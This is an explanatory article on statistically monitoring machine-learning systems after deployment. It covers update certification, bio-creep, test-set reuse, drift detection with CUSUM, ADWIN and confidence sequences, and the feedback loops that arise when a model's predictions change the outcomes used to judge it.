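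The method certifies only the net difference, so it could pass the tutor above despite its 40 new errors. It also needs outputs that a computer can compare as same or different. That works for marking answers but not for written hints, whose wording changes almost every time.

Some flips also happen without an update. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, re-ran unchanged language models with their inputs grouped into different batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. This changed less than 1% of multiple-choice decisions in their two main models, but changed the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended chat replies. A company should therefore run the old version twice, count the flips between the two runs, and attribute only the flips beyond that number to an update.

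If the 40 new errors are all on decimals, separate scores for each topic will reveal them. Small groups create another problem, which *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) explains well. Many teams release an update unless a test detects harm, and the less data they have, the less likely the test is to detect it. In one of the paper's calculations, an update lowers a group's score by 20 points, the permitted loss is 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. The usual rule releases this update 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence that the loss is within the limit releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

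The stricter rule, called a non-inferiority test, needs a lot of data. When Zhang and colleagues tried a conservative form of it on models that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test images per digit, the old model stayed in place in every run. For the tutor, suppose the two versions disagree on 8% of answers and are equally accurate. The company would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is less than one percentage point worse. People would have to grade only the 400 or so on which the versions disagree.

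### Declaring what an update will change

An update usually has a purpose, such as better marking of fractions, and changes elsewhere are suspicious even if the average score doesn't fall. Usama and Qadir proposed a way to certify that an update changed only what its developer said it would. Regulators in the United States and the European Union already accept some changes that a developer declared in advance, but Usama and Qadir knew of no existing method that could show that an update to a language model made only the declared changes.

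Before training, the developer defines the region of inputs that the update should affect and publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited it later. After training, the old and new models both process live cases. The measure of interest is

leakage = share of cases outside the declared region on which the two models decide differently

Leakage is measured by comparing one model with another, so the test cases don't need correct answers. The certificate means that leakage is below a chosen limit, with a stated chance of error. For a 2% limit and a 5% chance of error, an update that changes nothing outside its region can pass after 172 unlabelled cases. The stated chance of error holds however often the developer checks the result. By contrast, when an ordinary confidence bound was recalculated every five cases, simulated updates with leakage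 of exactly 2% passed 33% of the time.

Most ordinary updates did badly. Usama and Qadir trained models on narrow tasks, then tested them on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. After training on 2,000 medical questions, one model changed 22% of its decisions on medical questions and about 10% on the others. There were many more non-medical questions, so two thirds of the changes fell outside the declared region. Across the medical and legal updates to the two main models, accuracy outside the region moved by at most 1.3 points, even though 7% to 13% of decisions there switched between right and wrong.

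The most effective remedy was to train the updated model to keep the old model's decisions on a separate set of unlabelled questions. This reduced the medical update's leakage from 9.9% to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on how strongly the training enforced it. Updates trained this way typically received a certificate at a 5% limit after a few hundred to a few thousand cases. On one of the two main models, the training removed part of an already small improvement on medical questions.

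This kind of certificate covers how much an update changes the tutor's answers outside the declared region, not whether the answers get better. An update can make the tutor worse at fractions and still pass if fractions were the declared region, while an improvement elsewhere counts as leakage. A developer that declares every input gets zero leakage automatically, so the certificate has to report the size of the region. Average leakage can also hide large local changes. For example, one update that edited facts had leakage of only 5.3% but changed about 90% of the answers to a set of questions about neighbouring facts. For open-ended chat, even the unchanged model failed the test when it ran in different batches, so the tutor's company could use the method for marking but not for hints.

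Leakage also builds up over successive updates. After four ordinary updates, changes outside all the declared regions had reached 19% for one model and 41% for the other, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% with the remedy.

### How small permitted losses add up

Suppose the tutor is right 90% of the time at launch, and each month the company releases an update if it is at most one percentage point worse than the previous version. After twelve updates, the tutor could be right only 78% of the time, even though every update passed its test and every test result was correct.

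Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in simulated diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

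In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which one got worse. Under a policy of comparing each proposal with the last approved version, about nine updates passed over 200 rounds, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

Comparing each proposal with the launch version instead kept both at about 78%. That policy failed in another simulation because comparing only with launch allows a product to lose all the improvement it has made since. The proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately got worse and better. The launch version scored 70% on both measures. The launch-only policy ended at 75%, while policies that also considered later versions ended at 80%.

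Feng and colleagues recommend approving a proposed version only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They combine this with an error budget, because a company that runs enough tests will eventually approve a bad model by luck. In their simulations, the budget allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of fifteen rounds. Each new test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. A more generous variant enlarges the budget whenever a new version is clearly better than the previous benchmark. Both variants kept sensitivity and specificity at about 78% in the first simulation.

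The protection slows good updates. When every proposal was a real improvement of four points, average sensitivity over the run was 75% under the basic budget, 77% when the company compared only with the last version, and 79% when it approved everything.

A changing population causes more serious problems. In a simulation where the better of two models kept changing, the budget policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a company that never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies how to design approval rules that still control errors when the data shift, as they normally do for adaptive products.

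Spreading one error budget over an unlimited series of updates, as Balachandran does, limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, but it doesn't stop the tutor's twelve-point fall. Even if each update is less than one point worse than its predecessor, as certified, twelve updates can lose almost twelve points. The error budget therefore doesn't rule out bio-creep, although Balachandran argues that it does. Zhang and colleagues point out that tolerances accumulate in this way, and suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a budget for the total loss. The tutor's company could allow a total loss of two points, so an update that lost 1.5 would leave half a point for all later updates combined. It should measure the loss by running the reference copy on current cases, and also compare each candidate with the best earlier version.

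### Reusing one test set

All these comparisons need test cases, and good ones are expensive, so companies reuse them. Each result then influences what the developers try next. In a set of 100 patients, for example, some irrelevant measurement will match the disease by chance, and a change that exploits it will raise the score on those patients but not on others. This can happen even if the developers never see the cases and don't intend to cheat, because they keep whichever changes score well.

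In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. They started from the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and they told the developer only whether each change had passed. Each test had a 10% chance of approving a bad change, but the full series approved at least one 75% of the time. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average.

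Trying many candidates at once has a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and released any that passed at the usual 5% level, at least one was released in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

That correction becomes severe when the developer uses each result to choose the next change. The developer could propose one change after a pass and another after a failure, so fifteen rounds contain 32,767 possible tests. Splitting the allowance equally among them makes each test very hard to pass. Feng and colleagues made the correction less severe by passing the allowance from each approved change to later tests and by accounting for how similar successive models are. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, their best method approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with 2 under the equal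 split, while still giving the developer only pass-or-fail results.

Another approach adds random noise to the results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a reusable test set and noted that the only safe approach known until then was to collect a new one each time. Feng and colleagues judge that noise-based methods need far more test data than many fields can supply.

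Fresh cases solve the reuse problem and represent current users, but their difficulty varies from month to month. A fixed set keeps difficulty constant, though it becomes outdated and developers gradually fit their models to it, so it helps to use both. The tutor's company could draw 400 new sessions each month and run the candidate, the current version and the reference copy on all of them to measure learning directly. It could also keep a fixed set that the developers never see and use it a few times a year. If the score on the fixed set has risen by four points since launch, but the current version does no better than the reference copy on fresh cases, the likely explanation is overfitting or a fixed set that no longer resembles what pupils do.

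When a product retrains on live use, today's test cases can end up in next month's training data. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes three workflows for dividing new data among training, validation and test sets as a model develops. The company should divide the tutor's data by pupil. If some of a pupil's sessions go into the training set and others into the test set, the model may score well because it has already learned that pupil's habits.

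## Detecting drift in live data

Running an old version beside a new one can explain a fall in quality, but someone first has to notice a change. Between releases, a drift detector signals such changes. It is a rule that raises an alarm when a stream of live data stops looking normal.

### Watching inputs and watching errors

Some detectors measure how far a recent sample of inputs lies from a sample taken while the system was working well. They don't require true labels, so a company can run them within hours of collecting the data. Other detectors track the error rate, which does require true labels, and *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) notes that such labels are costly.

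Input detectors miss concept drift, in which the correct answers change while the inputs look the same. Suppose an AI tutor mis-marks 5% of pupils' answers. The school district then starts requiring fractions in lowest terms, so 4/8 no longer counts as a correct answer for 1/2. If 3% of answers are correct except that they aren't simplified, and the tutor keeps accepting them, its error rate rises to 8%. An error detector can catch this, unless its labels come from the old answer key.

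Drift monitors can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 numbers, which its final layer combines into predictions. The researchers altered the numbers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed the same to more than twelve decimal places. A monitor tracking the numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, and one tracking the outputs raised none.

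Badea and colleagues then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating and darkening them. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the second in 52%. The researchers also tested how well different signals predicted the harm each alteration did to the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. The size of the change in the 1,024 numbers was no better than guessing the average harm, but three of the output signals were better. The ranking depended on the measure of harm, and a signal based on the 1,024 numbers best predicted losses in AUC. Both classifiers also fell below the researchers' own minimum standard on this dataset, so the exact percentages may not apply to a better model.

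Error rates can miss real changes too. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. The classifier's AUC, averaged over many conditions, hardly changed. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave, but with a delay. Averaging was part of the problem, because when the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, scores for single conditions changed more than the combined score.

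In the same study, input detectors worked unevenly. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but detected an increase in those over 65 only when it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. With only 500 images, the detector never found significant evidence that the share of male patients had changed, however large the simulated change. A small clinic might need months to collect enough scans.

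An alarm about inputs also doesn't identify what caused the change. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a shopping site whose logs show a sudden drop in visits from younger users. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has skewed the traffic for a week, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the right response is to retrain the model, and if someone has broken the logging, it is to repair the data. Engineers who get many alarms about temporary changes, like the one caused by the campaign, stop reading them.

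An alarm from a detector that monitors inputs is a good reason to pay for labels sooner than planned, but only the labels can show whether the system has got worse.

### The CUSUM algorithm

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up small daily excesses until the total is too large to be chance. Suppose people check 100 of the tutor's marks each day, and the usual error rate is 5%. The company then takes these steps.

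1. Set the baseline, here 5%, from weeks when the system was working normally.
2. Choose the smallest rise worth catching quickly, here a rise to 8%.
3. Set the allowance to half that rise, here 1.5 percentage points.
4. Each day, take the error rate, subtract the baseline and the allowance, and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold, here 10 points.

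As a formula, the fourth step is

total today = max(0, total yesterday + today's error rate − baseline − allowance).

On a normal day the tutor's total changes by 5 − 5 − 1.5 = −1.5 points, so it stays near zero. After the rule about lowest terms takes effect, the total grows by 8 − 5 − 1.5 = 1.5 points a day. It reaches 9 points on day 6 and 10.5 on day 7, when the alarm should go off. A single day at 12% adds 5.5 points, which four normal days cancel.

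The allowance determines which changes the chart ignores. The total starts to grow at 6.5%, so a rise to 6% will rarely cause an alarm. A jump to 15% adds 8.5 points a day and causes an alarm on day 2. According to lecture notes by Bourazas (2026) in *Statistical Process Control*, the best allowance is half the target rise, because it gives the shortest delay in detecting that rise among charts with the same rate of false alarms.

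The threshold sets the price of speed. With 100 checks a day, the tutor's chart would perform roughly as follows.

| Threshold | Days to catch a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 3 months |
| 10 points | 7 | Nearly 4 years |
| 15 points | 11 | About 50 years |

Raising the threshold from 5 points to 10 delays detection by three days and removes nearly all the false alarms. Raising it to 15 adds four more days of delay for little practical benefit. These figures depend heavily on the number of checks. If people checked only 25 marks a day, the daily rate would be twice as noisy, and a threshold of 10 points would give a false alarm about every 25 days. The company therefore has to work out the threshold from its own baseline weeks rather than copy one from another product.

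CUSUM can also track other numbers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that checks whether predicted probabilities match what happens. It would suit the tutor's learner model, which predicts whether pupils will answer correctly, because their answers arrive within seconds. When the model gives pupils a 90% chance of answering correctly, about 90% of them should. The chart needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so a school could run it without access to the software.

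*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to track the share of cancers that a model found. CUSUM detected a sharp, lasting drop quickly and with few false alarms, though sharp drops are easier to detect. FDA researchers have also applied it to a model's inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues simulated a hospital that sent 100 images a day to a chest X-ray model. The share that weren't suitable chest X-rays rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%, and the researchers detected the rise within two days. They first had to train a network to describe the images, because simple statistics such as average brightness didn't separate chest X-rays from other scans.

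### ADWIN's adjustable window

Unlike CUSUM, ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't require the company to say in advance what is normal or how large a rise matters. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it so that users wouldn't have to guess how fast their data would change (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007).

Choosing the size of a fixed window is difficult. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) explains that a large window gives precise averages but can miss a rapid change, while a small one catches sudden changes but may overlook gradual ones. ADWIN instead keeps a window of recent results that grows while nothing changes. After each new result, it tries dividing the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and discards the older part.

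Suppose the window holds 60 days at a 5% error rate followed by ten days at 8%. Splitting it at day 30 compares 5% with 5.75%, a difference that might be chance, while splitting it at day 60 compares 5% with 8%. If there are enough cases to make the second difference convincing, ADWIN drops the first 60 days, leaving only the days at 8%.

The method has mathematical limits on both false alarms and missed changes, and the user sets its sensitivity with a single number. It works well for software that must retrain itself on current data. Its drawback for judging quality is that its baseline becomes 8% after the alarm. If nobody acts on that alarm, there won't be another unless the error rate changes again. CUSUM with a baseline of 5% would keep adding to its total until someone fixed the problem.

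### Why repeated ordinary tests mislead

A company might skip both methods and simply run a significance test each morning, comparing yesterday's error rate with the baseline. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Over thirty independent daily tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

A system tested for drift every day will probably fail at least one test in its first month even if it is stable. If each test also includes data from earlier days, the tests are no longer independent, and the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly but still keeps growing. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found that rules based on CUSUM avoid this problem, keeping false alarms close to the intended 5% on models whose accuracy was constant.

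Dividing the 5% among the tests solves the problem for a planned month, with each day's test run at 0.17%. But a monitor has no planned last day, so the shares have to keep shrinking. One standard scheme makes them proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. By day 30, the test would run at about 0.003% and miss all but very large changes.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate at one sample size chosen beforehand, so checking it after every new case raises the chance of error. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An analyst can therefore check after each case, stop whenever the result seems clear, and still be wrong at most 5% of the time.

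A confidence sequence gives wider intervals than the ordinary method. With a common type, the margin for a 90% pass rate on 400 cases grows from 2.9 points to about 4.5 at best. A team that really will look only once, at the end of term, should use the ordinary interval.

### Testing for a tolerated rise in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use confidence sequences to ask whether a model has become worse by more than its owner is willing to tolerate. Risk here means the average of some measure of loss, such as the error rate. They test the hypothesis

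live risk ≤ launch risk + tolerance

and raise an alarm only when the data contradict it. Changes that leave the risk alone, or raise it by less than the tolerance, count as benign.

Before launch, the company tests the model on labelled cases and calculates an upper bound on its risk, because the measured rate might be too low by chance. After launch, it uses a confidence sequence to update a lower bound on the live risk as labelled cases arrive. The alarm sounds when the live lower bound rises above the launch upper bound plus the tolerance. Suppose the tutor's launch error was 5% with an upper bound of 7%, and the tolerance is 3 points. The company gets an alarm once it is confident that the live error exceeds 10%. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the company sets at the start.

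Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They fed it clean images or images they had blurred, shifted or overlaid with zigzags. Only the shifted digits consistently caused an alarm. Shifting looks like the mildest change to a person, and a detector that measured how different the images looked might well have ranked it below the others.

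The test is deliberately slow to signal drift. The tutor's rise from 5% to 8% would never trigger it, because 8% is below the 10% upper bound, whereas a CUSUM tuned to that rise detects it in a week. A larger launch test would help by bringing the upper bound closer to the measured 5%.

The method can also be slow to detect a change because, when quality varies over time, it tracks the average risk since monitoring began. If the tutor's risk is 5% for 300 days and then rises to 15%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 10%. The remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the company starts one a day, false alarms will be at least 1,000 days apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops a related method and finds that the expected delay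 shrinks as the harm grows.

### The case for formal tests in medicine

Hospitals rarely monitor AI this carefully. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after launch. The review examined gaps in reporting, so some of the other tools may have had unpublished plans. Dolin and colleagues describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and point out that patients may already have been harmed by the time clinicians notice a decline in a tool's performance.

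They use "statistically valid" to mean that a method states its error rates in advance, lists its assumptions and gives reproducible results. They propose that the hospital first test whether its data have changed since launch. If the data have changed, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance, then looks for the affected patients. A further test compares where errors occur as well as how many there are, because an average can hide a decline in one group.

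The strongest argument for formal tests is accountability. If a hospital has written down its tolerance and error rates, a regulator can check whether it followed them. Dolin and colleagues also consider letting the model adapt continuously instead of testing it. They reject this because online updates need frequent labels, can fit noise, and leave no stable version to examine. These are good reasons not to treat adaptation as a form of monitoring.

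Their sequence has a gap when the system itself adapts. It looks for a change in the data first and tests performance only if it finds one. A bad update can lower performance while patients, diseases and correct diagnoses all stay the same, so the first test would find nothing. For an adaptive system, the performance test has to run on its own schedule. Dolin and colleagues also limit their proposal to predictive models, excluding language models, and they list detecting gradual decline from few labels as an unsolved problem.

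*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, June 2026) proposes applying similar methods to audits, which have usually been occasional inspections. Auditors would write each requirement as a measurable constraint and then keep estimating the risk that the live system violates it. For the tutor, a constraint might be that it mis-marks fewer than 8% of answers. The estimate would have to allow for missing labels, changing users and the influence of the people who work with the system. When the risk passed an agreed level, someone would have to intervene.

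Writing the constraint may be harder than testing it. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, software used in US criminal courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than others, while the developer replied that its scores were equally accurate across groups. An auditing tool later supported both claims, because each side had used a different definition of fairness. A safety constraint is even harder to write, because safety often has no agreed definition.

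The paper sets out a vision but doesn't test it. Under its proposal, an audit would succeed if the findings led to a later version of the system that passed. A company could pass by overfitting its system to the audit, so auditors would need new cases for each round.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Drift detectors compare current data with a baseline, and for an adaptive system both fixed and moving baselines cause problems. In quality control, as Franck and colleagues note, the baseline is normally a target or an estimate from an initial period. Research on drift in machine learning more often uses the average of all the data so far. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of drift in e-commerce data, uses both a fixed reference sample and one that moves just behind the current data. It uses the fixed one for its large commercial dataset, partly because this takes much less computing.

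The difference matters most when quality declines slowly. Suppose the tutor's error rate rises by one percentage point a month, from 5% at launch to 17% after a year, and the company uses the CUSUM chart above with three baselines. Without daily noise, the results would be as follows.

| Baseline | Alarm | Error rate at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch rate of 5% | After about 10 weeks | 7.3% |
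| Average of all days since launch | After about 4 months | 9.2% |
| Average of the previous 30 days | Never | – |

With the last baseline, each day is only about half a point worse than the month before it. That is less than the 1.5-point allowance, so the total stays at zero while the error rate more than triples. This is the same problem as bio-creep, except that it can occur without any updates.

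ADWIN does better than a 30-day window because its window keeps growing until the change is clear. But it drops the older data after each alarm, so a team that judges each alarm separately might dismiss several small rises without adding them up.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it flags changes that the company wanted. By December, pupils who have mastered simple fractions should be getting harder questions and answering fewer of them correctly. A detector that compares December with September will raise an alarm about both changes every day. Eventually somebody will turn the detector off, and it will then miss real faults too. Some of these changes also come from the system's influence on its own data, and no choice of baseline can separate those out.

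It helps to choose the baseline separately for each measure. The mix of questions, the length of hints and the share of right answers are supposed to change as the tutor adapts, so a recent baseline is sensible for these, and an alarm means only that something changed abruptly. Everyone agrees which direction is better for marking errors and results on an unaided test, so these should keep a fixed baseline. If the company wants to move that baseline, a named person should approve the change and record the old value, so that a series of small concessions stays visible.

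Even a marking error rate can rise for an innocent reason, since harder questions are harder to mark. The company can allow for this by running the reference copy on the same daily sample and feeding the difference into the CUSUM chart:

daily difference = current version's error rate − reference copy's error rate.

The launch version stays fixed, while the cases used to test it change with the users. If harder questions raise the error rates of both the launch version and the current version from 5% to 8%, the difference between them stays at zero. If only the current version's error rate rises to 8%, the difference is 3 points. With an allowance of 1.5 points a day and a threshold of 10, the alarm again goes off on about day 7.

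The false-alarm rate of such a chart needs careful control when the current version keeps changing. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a CUSUM that recalculates its limits as it runs, which controls false alarms even while the algorithm, or the way doctors use it, changes. The paper also explains that a system that learns from its mistakes still needs a monitor, because many online learning methods guarantee good performance only on average over a long period, which doesn't rule out a sudden bad week.

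Comparing the current version with the reference copy can't detect a decline that both share. When the district starts requiring fractions in lowest terms, the launch version and the current one both keep accepting 4/8. Both error rates rise to 8%, so the difference between them stays at zero. The company therefore also needs a limit on the current version's own error rate, like those Vadlamani and colleagues propose for audits.

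## When the system changes the data used to judge it

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless staff treat them early. An alert flags 120 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating. The hospital then checks the alert against its records, which show only what happened after treatment.

| | Without treatment | In the records |
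|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 120 | 40 of 120 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 of 880 | 20 of 880 |
| Precision | 67% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 67% |

The alert was right about two thirds of the patients it flagged, but its recorded precision (the share of flagged patients who deteriorate) is one third. Its recall, or sensitivity, falls from 80% to 67% because the records contain only 60 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged. Better treatment would make the alert look even worse, and if staff had saved all 80 flagged patients who would otherwise have deteriorated, its recorded precision would be zero.

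A drift detector run on these records would raise an alarm even though the alert had succeeded. Running two versions on the same cases doesn't help either, although it usually shows whether the model is worse or the cases are harder. A candidate that flags the same patients except the 40 whom treatment saved would have the same recall on the records as the current alert and better precision (50% against 33%). In use, it would miss those 40 patients, and they would deteriorate.

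*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a simulation of this effect that used a published model based on hospital records. From the untreated patients whom the model had flagged, the researchers relabelled some as treated and changed some of those patients' bad outcomes to good ones. The model's AUC fell sharply as treatment became more common and more effective, even though its predictions were as good as before.

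### What a retrained model learns

A model retrained on the hospital's records learns that patients like the 120 have a 33% risk. If the alert threshold is 50%, the new version doesn't flag these patients, nobody treats them early, and 80 of them deteriorate. The next retraining puts the risk back at 67%, and the alert returns.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proved that repeated retraining can end in this kind of oscillation, or can settle on scores that predict their own effect. The proof assumes that each new model fits its data perfectly, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem. In one example, a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors take patients off the drug. A new score that links the original prescriptions to later admissions then underestimates the drug's danger.

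The damage depends on how often the alert changes what happens to the patient. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used since 2020 to predict deterioration on its medical wards. They followed 100 consecutive alerts through surveys and chart reviews, then used the results to simulate retraining. Each simulated retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

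Another simulation, on 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems, found larger effects, though the two studies used different measures and aren't directly comparable. A model that predicted deaths lost 9 to 39 percent specificity after retraining (HealthDay, 2023). According to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, one model can also spoil the data for another. An alert that prevents sepsis also prevents some deaths, which distorts the records a later mortality model would learn from.

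Colacci and colleagues found that, before retraining, it may help to drop flagged patients who didn't deteriorate. In the example above, that removes the 40 saved patients but also the 40 false alarms. The remaining 40 flagged patients all deteriorated, so the new model would put their risk at 100% instead of 67%. AUC could easily fail to show this overestimate, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

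### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the general problem its name. A prediction is performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In symbols, a model with parameters θ produces data with distribution D(θ), and its performative risk is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

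PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is a case, consisting of inputs and an outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss once each model's own effects are counted:

θ_stable minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

θ_optimal minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ)

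An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference. A coin lands heads 70% of the time when nobody forecasts it. A forecast above 50% raises the chance of heads, and one below 50% lowers it, by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it adds 5 points and heads then comes up 75% of the time. A forecast of 83% makes heads come up only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188). This is because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the 6-point mismatch adds.

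"Optimal" here means best at predicting, and neither kind of model is necessarily good for patients. Suppose hospital staff treat a share of the 120 flagged patients equal to their risk score, and treatment halves a patient's risk. The first score is 67%, so staff treat two thirds of them and 44% deteriorate. The retrained score is 44%, so staff treat fewer patients and 52% deteriorate. With further retraining, the score moves to 52%, then 49%, and settles at 50%. That score is accurate, but 60 of the 120 patients deteriorate under it, compared with 53 under the first score. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make a similar objection to treating stability as the goal.

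Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model: a change of one unit in the parameters moves the distribution of the data by at most ε. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how firmly the data pin down the best fit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. In words, retraining settles down if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss clearly favours one fit. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error of the hospital's score, γ and β are equal and ε is 1/3, so each retraining leaves at most a third of the gap.

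If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. With an alert that switches on at 50%, a tiny change in the score can decide whether anyone gets treated, so no finite ε exists and the alert can keep switching on and off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. These would reduce the hospital's swings, but the score still wouldn't show patients' risk without treatment. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk.

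The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This is unlikely to hold in a hospital, where doctors learn to trust or ignore an alert and the mix of patients changes.

### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can harm patients and appear more accurate as a result. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer of them. The centre decides to treat only those with the best chance of surviving six months, which a model predicts from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited, and they die early, as the model predicted.

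Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 survive with radiotherapy but only 20 without it. Under the new policy, the number of survivors falls from 110 to 90, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

Whether a rise in AUC is good therefore depends on which patients the model selects for treatment and which ones doctors treated before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out the possibilities for a simple case.

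| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Low risk | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the first row and the hospital's alert is in the last. The table assumes that the model divides patients into two groups by a single feature and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model already deployed without a proper trial.

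Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, can reveal problems that AUC misses. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A tool that improves care by changing treatment should therefore lose some calibration after deployment.

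Retraining removes the warning, because the new cancer model would correctly predict 20% survival. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with lung failure. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that puts oxygen into the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients don't get it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data won't show it.

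### Outcomes that nobody observes

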